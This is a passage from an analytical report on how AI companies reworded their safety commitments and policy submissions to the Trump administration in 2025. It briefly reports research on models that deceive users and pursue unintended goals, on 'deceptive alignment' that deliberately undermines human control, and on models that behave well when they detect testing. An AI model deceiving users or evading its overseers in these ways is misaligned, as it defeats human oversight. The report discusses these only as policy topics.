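There is better evidence that OpenAI borrowed the administration's wording than the reverse. In October 2025, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again and recommended that CAISI "guard against burdensome international regulations", which is nearly Lutnick's phrase from June. He also called the Pentagon the "Department of War", the administration's new name for it, after calling it the Department of Defense in March. Any lobbyist would make these small changes, but they suggest that OpenAI changed some of its vocabulary simply to address officials in their own terms.

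### Altman returns to the Senate

Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had asked another Senate panel to consider licensing. He now called for a single, light-touch federal framework that would not slow American companies down. When the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how a European-style system of prior approval would affect America's chances in the AI race, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

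Altman changed his policy as well as his wording between the two appearances. A licence to develop a model is prior approval, and in 2025 he did not say that he still favoured it for the most dangerous systems. The difference in scope might partly reconcile his answers, since in 2023 he had only the most powerful models in mind, while Cruz was asking about a heavy-handed system for the whole industry. Even so, the change is easier to establish than anything in the March submission, because the same man was answering much the same question from the Senate both times. His reasons are not clear from the testimony, but by 2025 he had seen Europe write its AI Act and the states introduce hundreds of bills, and he led a much larger business with more to lose from a delay.

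### Safety comes back as a reason to deregulate

Most of Lehane's October letter concerns electricity. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, called the difference an "electron gap", and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year to "fuel American AI dominance". He also wrote that OpenAI had been arguing since its infrastructure blueprint of November 2024 that national security required American leadership in AI. OpenAI was therefore making this case before Trump took office, though in the same month he was elected.

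The word "safety" appears much more often in this letter than in the March submission, and it has a new use. Lehane argued that federal rules were getting in the way of safety tests, and he gave two examples:

- American export law can treat sharing sensitive technical information with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export. A company may therefore need a licence before that colleague tests whether a model gives away chemical or biological secrets. Lehane wanted a general authorisation for such work with vetted staff.
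- Someone who checks whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if it does. He wanted immunity for responsible companies that run these tests in strict containment, under protocols approved by the Justice Department or a similarly reputable body.

Both problems are real, and both remedies would probably make models safer. OpenAI had found a way to argue for safety that this administration could accept, by proposing to remove rules.

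Lehane repeated the "front door" proposal, this time naming CAISI, and asked for the centre to have enough staff, test models and report on its work every year. He again did not mention loss of control. He also returned to the bargain over state laws. In March he had sought relief from state rules on "frontier model security". In October he changed the phrase to "frontier model security and safety", so the return of the word "safety" widened the category of state laws from which OpenAI wanted companies to be exempt. He left states a role in areas such as child safety, education and training for work.

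On 6 November 2025, ten days after Lehane's letter, OpenAI published a post on AI progress, written for a different audience, that described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them, and raised the question of whether the whole field should at some point slow down to study them. In the same post it argued against a patchwork of fifty state regimes, so its lobbying position had not changed. OpenAI still used safety vocabulary in 2025 for readers who might welcome it, but left it out or used it for another purpose in its two letters to the White House.

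### The missing "safely"

The best-known evidence about OpenAI's language is that it dropped the word "safely" from the mission description in its tax return. American charities file a public return each year, in which they briefly describe their mission. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 describes the mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and adds a sentence about deploying "safe AI technology". In the return for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, OpenAI shortened the description to "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

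Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, drew attention to the deletion of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. He read it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranked profit above the safety of its products (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune that the word had been in every previous filing (*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

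Gioino's own list of the wordings shows that the last claim is false. Ten days earlier, Willison (2026) extracted the mission line from each return in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, and the two lists agree on when OpenAI added and removed the safety words.

| Tax year | What OpenAI said it aimed to do | "Safely" | "Safe AI technology" | "Unconstrained" by financial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
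| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and share its plans openly | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the promise of openness | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
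| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | No | No | No |

OpenAI used "safely" in two of nine tax returns. The headline is also off by one, since six versions make five changes. The original goal that OpenAI gave the tax authorities when it applied for charitable status in 2016 did not include "safely" either, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

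The press was right that, until 2024, the mission line in OpenAI's tax returns had always included the phrase "safe AI technology". At first OpenAI said it would "help the world build" this technology, and from 2021 it said it would develop it itself. The phrase appears in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of the return for 2018, and in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020. The return for 2024 is the first whose mission line does not contain "safe" or any related word.

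OpenAI signed its tax returns for 2018, 2023 and 2024 in the November after each tax year ended. If it did the same for 2022, it added "safely" in late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, when the industry was talking about extinction. The word would then reflect the concerns of that period more than a founding principle, and its removal would fit the pattern of companies adjusting their language to the moment. This is an inference from the signing dates, and nothing OpenAI has published explains why it added the word.

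### Where the new sentence came from

OpenAI was using the new mission well before 2025. The same sentence, apart from a definition of AGI, appears in its 2018 Charter, also without "safely". OpenAI (2019) repeated the wording in March 2019, when it announced a company that could raise money from investors, and added "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world". The sentence appears again in a December 2024 post about OpenAI's corporate structure (OpenAI (2024)) and in Lehane's October letter. For about six years, OpenAI gave the public a different mission statement from the one it gave the tax authorities. In its tax return for 2018, it reported that it had released the Charter but left the older mission in the box at the top of the form.

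The simplest explanation is that OpenAI updated the return to match the wording it had already been using publicly. It signed the return three weeks after completing a restructuring, announced on 28 October 2025, that turned its nonprofit into the OpenAI Foundation and its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The restructuring was a natural time either to tidy up the wording or to drop an awkward promise, and the wording alone doesn't show which OpenAI was doing.

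The tax return uses only the opening clause of the Charter's mission, and what it omits matters more than where the wording came from. The Charter's next sentence commits OpenAI to attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and a section on long-term safety follows. In 2019 the mission sentence itself included safe AGI. But OpenAI may not have been trying to remove safety from the tax return, because it discussed the subject a page after the new mission. In the account of the year's work, it wrote of AI "that safely benefits humanity" and described its new Safety and Security Committee, its grants for alignment research and its work with outside testers. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, also listed "building safe and aligned systems" among the new organisation's aims in *Built to benefit everyone*, his post announcing the restructuring.

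The other deleted phrase looks more consequential. OpenAI had described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in every tax return from 2016 to 2023, including those written after it had taken billions from Microsoft. Its old structure capped what investors could earn. The new one removed the caps and left the foundation with about 26 per cent of the business. This makes the phrase a clearer example than "safely" of something OpenAI could no longer honestly say. Ebrahim noticed both deletions, but the headlines focused on "safely".

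Gioino quoted OpenAI's explanation that it had "rephrased" its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The explanation repeats, word for word, the 2019 post's phrase about attempting to build safe AGI, so OpenAI seems to have been describing the rewording of that period. In it, OpenAI did not say why the tax return changed in 2025 or why the half of the sentence about safe AGI was left out. Neither Ebrahim nor Gioino reported an answer from the company to the criticism.

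Ebrahim conceded that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses its mission, and quoted its statement that the mission requires advancing "capability, safety, and positive impact" together. His better argument is that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the business accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentions it, especially as all but one of the directors sit on both boards. The restructuring agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, partly addresses this concern. It gives a safety committee on the foundation's board the power to halt a release, and lets the foundation appoint the directors of the business.

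The agreement also makes the short mission statement more important than before, because the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not finances, on questions of safety and security. A sensible director would infer from the statement that AGI cannot benefit all of humanity if it is unsafe, whereas the mission line in the 2022 and 2023 returns mentioned safety explicitly.

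## How did Anthropic's wording change?

After the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic said in a statement that the next summit should not repeat "this missed opportunity". Euronews (2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was disappointed that the summit had not done more about the risks of AGI. The hosts had given those risks little attention. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, loss of human control came up at side events, while the leaders preferred to talk about action and faster progress.

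Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its purpose, so it had more reason than its rivals to keep using the word. That makes it the best test of how far the change in vocabulary spread.

The statement mixes the language of security with the language of safety. Amodei began with the need for democracies to lead in AI and to stop authoritarian countries from using it for military dominance, a position Vance could have endorsed. He then turned to "growing security risks", in which he included terrorists seeking weapons but also "the autonomous risks of powerful AI systems". He cited the International AI Safety Report on "loss of control", and added that Anthropic's own research had found models that deceive their users and pursue unintended goals, even after seemingly innocuous training.

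None of that needs an adversary, so Amodei had to broaden the word "security" to include a model that misbehaves by itself. On that basis, he also asked governments to enforce transparency about the safety plans that companies had promised in Seoul, and to help measure models' autonomy as well as their use in cyber attacks and weapons.

### The submission of 6 March

About three weeks later, and a week before OpenAI, Anthropic (2025) sent OSTP its comment on the AI Action Plan. The company opened by supporting the effort to strengthen America's "dominance and leadership" in AI, and closed by hoping that America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". It predicted that powerful AI, which it compared to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", would arrive during Trump's term, perhaps by late 2026 or 2027. It urged the government to treat the technology as a critical national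 asset.

Anthropic introduced itself as a frontier developer working on "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems, and as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the country. Those adjectives describe aims of alignment research in engineering terms, so an official new to the field could easily have missed the connection. The word "safety" appears in the ten-page document only in the names of government institutes and the title of Bengio's report. Anthropic did not write about catastrophe, misaligned models or loss of control.

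It put the testing of models first among its requests, and put it under national security. The government, it wrote, should be able to assess any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for "potential national security uses and misuses". "Uses" is a notable addition, because an evaluator who found that a model was very good at breaking into networks would be reporting an asset as well as a danger. Anthropic asked the administration to:

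- preserve the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and build on the agreements it had signed with companies;
- have NIST develop national security tests together with the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and others;
- give the testers classified computing facilities and a team that understood both AI and national security.

Anthropic cited its own product as part of its evidence. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in internal tests and checked it in exercises with the American and British institutes. It also reported that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about turning biology into a weapon, even when the wording was plainly malicious, but it did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct threat. In his letter for OpenAI,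 Lehane also dwelt on DeepSeek, but he did not report a similarly alarming improvement in any OpenAI model.

Anthropic also wrote that if there was evidence of "critical national security risks", the government should require developers to test for them. This was a real request for regulation, made to an administration that disliked it. It was also oddly hesitant, since Anthropic presented some evidence of that kind in the next paragraph, with the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic didn't say how much more evidence would make a risk "critical", and it left that decision to a government it thought was not yet equipped to make it.

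Anthropic came closest to mentioning loss of control in the last of its eight recommendations on protecting AI companies from theft and misuse. It proposed that the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence study what requirements might one day ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act with little supervision. A safety researcher would recognise this as a worry about losing control of AI. But Anthropic introduced the list with thieves and ended it with "bad actors", so an official could reasonably have taken "control" to mean keeping the model out of Chinese hands.

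Many of Anthropic's other requests would please any AI company. It wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, faster permits, and a government-wide search for work involving text, images, audio or video that AI could assist. It also asked for tighter limits on chip exports. Unlike OpenAI, it did not ask for protection from liability or relief from state laws.

The summary on Anthropic's website is milder than the submission the company sent to officials. It keeps national security testing as the first of six topics, but leaves out the AI Safety Institute, the possibility of compulsory tests and the study of agentic models.

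### What Anthropic had asked for in 2023

In July 2023 Amodei testified before the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present. In two or three years, people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Later, systems with enough autonomy might threaten "humanity as a whole". He used the term "existential risk" for this last threat and called it "at least potentially real".

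Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the middle group of risks, which he described as "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security". Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon that can't be found on Google. The models could fill in some of them, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected that to change within two to three years. The worrying results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came about nineteen months later, so Anthropic was following up on a hazard it had forecast and described as a national security threat before Trump's 2024 election.

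The differences are in other parts of the testimony.

| Subject | Amodei's testimony, July 2023 | Anthropic's OSTP submission, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible threat to humanity, and tests could measure whether systems can "escape control" | A study of "control over and security of" agentic models |
| Tests before release | Compulsory for new models, which would have to pass | Compulsory if evidence of critical national security risks appears |
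| Slower development | A real possibility, and perhaps "a necessary outcome" | Not mentioned |
| Bias and misinformation | Tests could cover both | Not mentioned |
| Controls on chips | Keep America's lead, and so leave room for strict rules at home | Keep America's lead |
| Who should run the tests | NIST | NIST and the AI Safety Institute |

The row on chips may contain the most important change. In 2023 Amodei told the senators that securing the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". On this argument, a lead over China would give the country time to be cautious. In 2025 Anthropic asked for tighter controls on the same chips but no longer gave that reason, and somebody who read only the later document would think the goal was just to stay ahead.

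Anthropic had asked for a capable government laboratory before either document. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), sent that June to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, complained that nobody had a robust process for evaluating advanced AI and proposed an auditing framework. The company had also campaigned for more money for NIST, including in *An AI policy tool for today*, whose accompanying memo recommended raising the agency's budget by $15 million over its 2023 level. These papers argued mainly from accountability and measurement, and China was far from central.

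Anthropic's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of the company describing the same thing in new terms. When they signed it in August 2024, NIST said the agreement would support research on "capabilities and safety risks". Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said that "safe, trustworthy AI is crucial", as reported in Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Seven months later, Anthropic recommended the same agreement to the White House as a basis for testing models "for national security risks".

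### The commitments that left the website

On the day Anthropic sent its submission, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic's "Transparency Hub" no longer carried the commitments the company had made at the Biden White House in 2023. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, had noticed the change. The missing text included promises to share information about managing risks across the industry and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic had left up its commitments on sexual abuse imagery.

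Clark replied on X that the removal "isn't a change in substance" and had caused some confusion. He said Anthropic still followed the commitments and was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech took him to mean that the removal was unintentional. He may have meant that, but he did not say so in the words it quotes.

Anthropic restored the commitments. The version of its hub dated 28 August 2025 lists them fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2025). They may have returned much earlier, because another copy, marked as last updated on 19 November 2024, contains the same list (Anthropic, 2024). But that copy also mentions the February 2025 launch of the Anthropic Economic Index, so the company must have edited the page without changing the date. The copy could come from just before Anthropic removed the commitments or from after it restored them.

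The restored White House commitments appear only in the list at the end of the August page. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic noted after each practice which commitments it helped to fulfil, and it repeatedly cited the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments but never the White House ones. Still, the page includes all the practices behind the deleted promises. Anthropic wrote that it studied discrimination in its models and shared safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An awkward redesign of the web page would explain all this about as well as a political decision would. The timing of the deletion is suspicious, because it came six weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, but a company that wanted to drop the commitments would hardly have restored them while Trump was still in office.

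### "Catastrophic" comes back

In July 2025 Anthropic welcomed the AI Action Plan, praising its help with data centres, permits and government purchasing. It also wrote that the leading developers should meet basic, publicly verifiable standards for managing "the catastrophic risks posed by their systems". It had not used the word "catastrophic" in its March submission. Anthropic wanted these developers to report publicly on their safety tests, and said it would have liked the plan to do more about this.

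The White House plan had made some of this easier by calling for research into interpretability and control. Anthropic praised the government's interest in both under the heading "Promoting secure AI development". It also wrote that the stronger protections it had switched on for Claude Opus 4 showed that safety measures did not slow innovation. Two years earlier, Amodei had warned the Senate that proper standards might slow development substantially, and that the country might have to accept it. Both statements could be true, since the protections of 2025 were much less demanding than the tests he had in mind in 2023, but Anthropic had stopped making the less welcome point that standards might slow development.

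Anthropic openly disagreed with the administration on two matters. It opposed attempts to stop states from passing AI laws if the federal government failed to act, and called a ten-year moratorium on such laws "too blunt an instrument". It also objected to the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. Anthropic conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power, but argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which limits how much computation a model can do while working on a task. Allowing the sales, it wrote, would waste a chance "to extend American AI dominance". "Dominance" was the administration's favourite word, but Anthropic used it here to criticise the administration, not to flatter it. The objection is not proof of selflessness, because Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors were short of chips.

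### Sacks and Amodei

These efforts did not protect the company for long. In October 2025 Clark published a talk about his fears for the technology. He compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature and denied that it was a simple, predictable machine. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded by accusing Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit an established firm and burden its smaller rivals. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes this accusation and Sacks's talk of a "doomer industrial complex".

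Vance had warned in Paris about incumbents who ask for safety rules, and Sacks was applying that warning to Anthropic. It doesn't fit well with what Anthropic had asked for that summer. The company wanted disclosure rules for "leading AI model developers", and a firm does not usually capture a market by requesting rules that exempt its small competitors. The warning would have applied better to the compulsory tests for every new model that Amodei had proposed in 2023. Sacks could fairly reply that rules for large companies tend to spread to small ones, but that is a prediction about legislators and is little evidence of Anthropic's motives.

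Sacks had called Anthropic's models "woke" and the company a threat to start-ups. Amodei answered these charges one by one in a long statement, using Sacks's own vocabulary. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he promised that the models were not politically biased, that the company remained committed to American leadership in AI, and that it supported AI start-ups. 404 Media noted that he did not explain why he felt the need to say such obvious things. He still defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, which had annoyed Sacks. The Californian law, signed that September, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

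The episode shows that a company could be attacked for talking about safety. Anthropic had spent months writing about dominance and leadership, but a senior official still denounced it over one frank talk by a co-founder. Executives at competing companies who saw this would have learned to be careful about how they discussed safety.

Amodei became less guarded, at least in his own essays. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of powerful AI. The first risk he listed was AI systems turning against human interests of their own accord, ahead of terrorists, dictators and unemployment. In Paris he had started with the contest between democracies and autocracies, and in the Senate he had steered his listeners towards misuse. He also complained in the essay that politicians had gone from worrying about risk to pursuing opportunity, even though the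 danger was closer than in 2023.

Anthropic's formal documents had changed in the same way. According to its website, Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, partly to satisfy SB 53, a state law. The framework explicitly covers "AI sabotage and loss of control", a phrase Anthropic had left out of its advice to the White House.

### Translation or retreat?

One explanation for the March submission is that Anthropic put old requests into terms that the Trump administration would accept. In his 2023 testimony, when Biden was president, Amodei had already asked for federal testing by NIST, protection for model weights and controls on chips, and had defended them on grounds of national security. He told the senators that he did not press the longer-term dangers because he thought they were too abstract to make policy about, and that it might be best to approach them "indirectly",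 through nearer problems "that serve as practice for them". On this account, the March submission followed the same strategy without explaining it. Anthropic also kept several requests that were unlikely to please the administration. It named an institute created under Biden, which people expected Trump's officials to gut, and asked them to preserve it.

The less generous explanation is that Anthropic played down loss of control when it addressed the officials who were making policy. The best evidence is Amodei's Paris statement in February, which included deceptive models and "loss of control" under the heading of security. Anthropic could have done the same in March and asked for tests of autonomy in a single line, as Amodei had in Paris. Lutnick left loss of control off the list of CAISI's duties in June, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explicitly asked OSTP to include it.

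Anthropic's requests about chips, security and a government laboratory are better explained as a change of wording than a change of position. Its position did change on compulsory testing, which it had made conditional, and on a slowdown, which it no longer mentioned. These changes may not all be due to Trump. Anthropic cited *The case for targeted regulation*, a post from October 2024, before the election, in support of its sentence about required tests, so it may already have been retreating from the 2023 proposals.

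In July 2025 Anthropic encouraged CAISI to concentrate on "the most unique and acute national security risks", and gave biological weapons as its example. The disagreement about loss of control is over whether testing for biological misuse also prepares evaluators to test whether people can control a model. If it does, Anthropic lost little by asking only for the first. Some of the work does carry over, because a government laboratory needs early access to models, secure computers and good staff for either job. But practice at biological tests does not teach much about testing for loss of control, because the tests are quite different. In a biological test, an evaluator plays the malicious user and sees how much help the model gives. To test for loss of control, the evaluator has to find out what a model does when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong, and has to allow for the chance that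 it behaves well because it can tell that it is being tested.

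## Did Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI change their wording in the same way?

On 4 February 2025, a week before Vance spoke in Paris, Google replaced the AI Principles it had published in 2018 and dropped its promises not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. This was Google's best-known change of wording that year, and it had little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Google's principles

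Google wrote its original AI principles after an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that it did not renew, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy group critical of the revision. In 2018 Google set out seven objectives, including that AI should "be built and tested for safety", and four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Google would still pursue a technology likely to cause overall harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The bans on weapons and surveillance had no such exception, although Google planned to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

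Google's *AI Principles* now has three headings, starting with "Bold innovation", and no list of excluded uses. Much of the old safety language survives under the second heading, including human oversight, testing and safety research. Avoiding unfair bias, once a separate principle, now comes at the end of a bullet point. More importantly, Google replaced its bans with standards that need judgement. It promises oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights, and a weighing of benefits against "foreseeable risks". Under the 2018 principles it would have turned down a weapons contract whatever the benefits, but now somebody at Google can approve one by judging that it is consistent with those legal principles and that the benefits are large enough.

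Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the revision in Google's *Responsible AI*. They attributed it to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that democracies should lead. They did not mention the promises they were dropping. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about those promises, a spokesperson referred it to the same post. Senator Markey complained in a letter published by his office that Google's promise to "pursue AI responsibly" was too vague to replace the dropped promises.

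In the same post, Hassabis and Manyika announced a new version of Google's safety framework. It now covered "deceptive alignment", which they described as the risk of "an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control". So on the day Google dropped a rule about what its customers could do with AI, it wrote more about loss of control than before. Press coverage concentrated on weapons, which could give the impression that Google had stopped talking about dangerous AI.

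Google made the revision before Vance's speech, so the speech could not have caused it. The new administration could still have influenced it, because Trump had signed his executive order on AI twelve days earlier, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended the inauguration. But Google also had a commercial reason that predated both events. Markey's letter cites a 2021 WIRED article about the company's renewed efforts to work with the Pentagon. Google (2026) later attributed the revision to its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", which is consistent with almost any explanation.

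### What Google told the White House

Google's policy advice changed in a more familiar way. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), submitted to OSTP on 13 March, Google welcomed the goal of American "dominance", quoted Vance's wish to "catch lightning in a bottle" and looked forward to a "golden era of opportunity".

Some of this wording came from the government request that the companies were answering, which NITRD, a federal research coordination office, published with 10,068 responses. The request asked for actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation, so a company that repeated those phrases in its response did not reveal much about itself.

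In 2025, Google complained that policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and was pleased that this was "beginning to shift under the new Administration". Anthropic wrote nothing similar. Google's earlier post *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress* had called AI responsibility "a collective-action problem" and praised shared "institutions of governance". Google still wanted shared standards in 2025, as long as they were voluntary, but wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models", which would exclude the kind of licence that Altman had proposed in 2023.

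Google also asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that Google was less hostile to federal rules than OpenAI, provided that the rules dealt with particular applications of AI. Google even asked the administration to keep existing restrictions on how national security agencies use AI.

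On testing, Google used the language of security. It wanted the government to be able to evaluate frontier models in areas where officials know more than companies do, such as national security, cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing. A developer whose model had capabilities critical to national security would work with its own government on a narrow set of tests, and other countries would accept the results. This would have spared companies a lot of duplicated work, but it would also have made Washington's choice of hazards matter far more in other countries. Britain's institute kept working on loss of control, which was not on Lutnick's list of hazards that June, but under this norm Britain would have accepted American tests of American models.

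Google also cited security in opposing compulsory disclosures that could give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a successful attack, but a weak reason to withhold the fact that a model failed a test. Google did recommend model cards, short public reports on a model, as an industry norm.

Google did not mention deceptive alignment or loss of control in its submission to the White House, although it had added deceptive alignment to its own framework five weeks earlier. It mentioned progress towards AGI only as a reason to secure American leadership and national security. OpenAI and Anthropic also left their hardest safety problems out of their submissions.

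In its public post about the submission, Google kept the quotation from Vance but left out "dominance" and changed the "golden era" to a "new era". It also described protocols for the "potential risks" of frontier systems, where the submission had "potential national security risks". These small edits suggest that Google, too, chose its words to suit its audience.

### Microsoft answers a different question

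Microsoft (2024) told NIST in February 2024 that it was "committed to the practice of responsible AI". NIST had asked for comments on its tasks under Biden's order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A year later, OSTP asked the public about AI dominance, and Microsoft wrote mainly about infrastructure. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), drawing on a summary of the filing, listed faster permits, a stronger electric grid, worker training and access to data. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, Microsoft wrote that the United States must stay at the forefront of AI and that the company was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025.

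The harms in these two accounts are fraud, deepfakes and weak cybersecurity. Microsoft also supported NIST. None of this contradicts what Microsoft wrote in 2024, and most of the difference between the two letters probably comes from the questions they answered.

Microsoft had also been using the language of leadership for some time. In a statement for one of the Senate's AI forums in late 2023, Chappell wrote that AI could strengthen America's "national security and competitiveness", which is unsurprising because the forum was about national security. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, published an essay in early January 2025, between Trump's election and inauguration. *Microsoft Outlines Three-Part Strategy to Lead in AI* (Valverde, 2025) quotes Smith's view that "the next four years" could lay a foundation for a quarter-century of economic success. According to TelecomTalk's *Microsoft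 President Welcomes The Golden Opportunity for American AI*, Smith also warned that China was offering developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips, and he wanted a strategy to "rapidly support American AI around the world".

In May, Smith testified at the same Senate hearing as Altman. His statement, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), took its title from the committee's name for the hearing, so the title is not further evidence of a change.

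Microsoft wrote quite differently for the G7, whose members had asked AI companies to report on how they manage risk. In its April 2025 report, in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft named three capabilities that it tracks in its models: help with CBRN weapons, help with cyber attacks, and "advanced autonomy", meaning that a model can do expert-level work by itself, including AI research. Advanced autonomy would make loss of control more likely. Google's report in the same series kept deceptive alignment as a category of risk.

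### Meta moves the other way

Meta, whose executives had not signed the extinction statement, had less language about catastrophic risk to drop. In an open letter of July 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote of "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios" and argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could inspect them. He was also already writing about adversaries, arguing that Chinese spies could steal American models even if they were closed, and that closing them would deprive everyone else of their benefits.

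On 3 February 2025, the day before Google revised its principles, Meta published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, and organised it around "catastrophic outcomes". The framework covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Meta began using "catastrophic" more, applying it to misuse, just before its rivals left the word out of their letters to Washington.

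Meta's OSTP submission was mostly about openness. *PYMNTS* reported that Meta warned that restricting open models would let authoritarian regimes fill the gap. Meta also described open models as more secure and better suited to national security work, complained about differing state rules, and asked for an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use. Meta cited security as a reason to release model weights, while Anthropic cited it as a reason to guard them against theft. Readers can therefore infer very little about the policies a company wants from its use of security language.

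Zuckerberg then changed his tone in *Personal Superintelligence*, his letter of July 2025, writing that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not explain in that passage what the new concerns were. Fortune (2025) took these statements as a sign that Meta's AI might soon be too powerful to release openly.

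Meta may also have had a commercial motive. It was spending heavily on AI, and a company that wants to keep an expensive model to itself can present that choice as caution. Even so, Zuckerberg cited safety in mid-2025, a week after the White House published its Action Plan, which encouraged open models. If companies had simply been copying the administration, he would have had good reason to keep praising openness.

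### Musk and xAI

Elon Musk had warned about AI for longer and more loudly than the head of any other frontier developer. In an open letter in March 2023, he and the other signatories called for a pause and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". He launched xAI publicly that July. He did not soften his warnings after joining the Trump administration in January 2025 as an adviser on cutting government spending. He was then among the most powerful officials in the government and had little need to worry about how the others would react. At the end of February, more than two weeks after Vance's speech, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was about a 20 per cent chance of annihilation.

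The company's own texts are much milder. A draft risk framework that xAI published in February 2025 discussed both malicious use and loss of control in terms of benchmarks and safeguards, and xAI kept loss of control in its policy. In July the company announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The short statement said that xAI "supports AI safety", but called other parts of the European rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation". These texts show no clear shift in wording, but xAI was a young company and had published little policy writing before 2025 to compare them with. Musk's personal estimates of the odds of disaster are a poor substitute for earlier company policy, because they do not commit xAI to anything.

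### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to promote the "safe and responsible development" of frontier models. One of its first aims was to advance AI safety research. By March 2025 Amazon and Meta had joined, but xAI had not.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), submitted to OSTP on 14 March, described the Forum's purpose as "the secure development and deployment of frontier AI systems". It said the Forum helped companies manage "the most significant national security and public safety risks" and focused mainly on CBRN weapons and advanced cyber threats. "Secure" had replaced "safe", and the remaining "safety" was mostly "public safety", a phrase people also use about policing and fires. The Forum still wrote of "the science of AI security and safety", with security first, and ended by hoping for "secure,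 safe, and innovative" AI.

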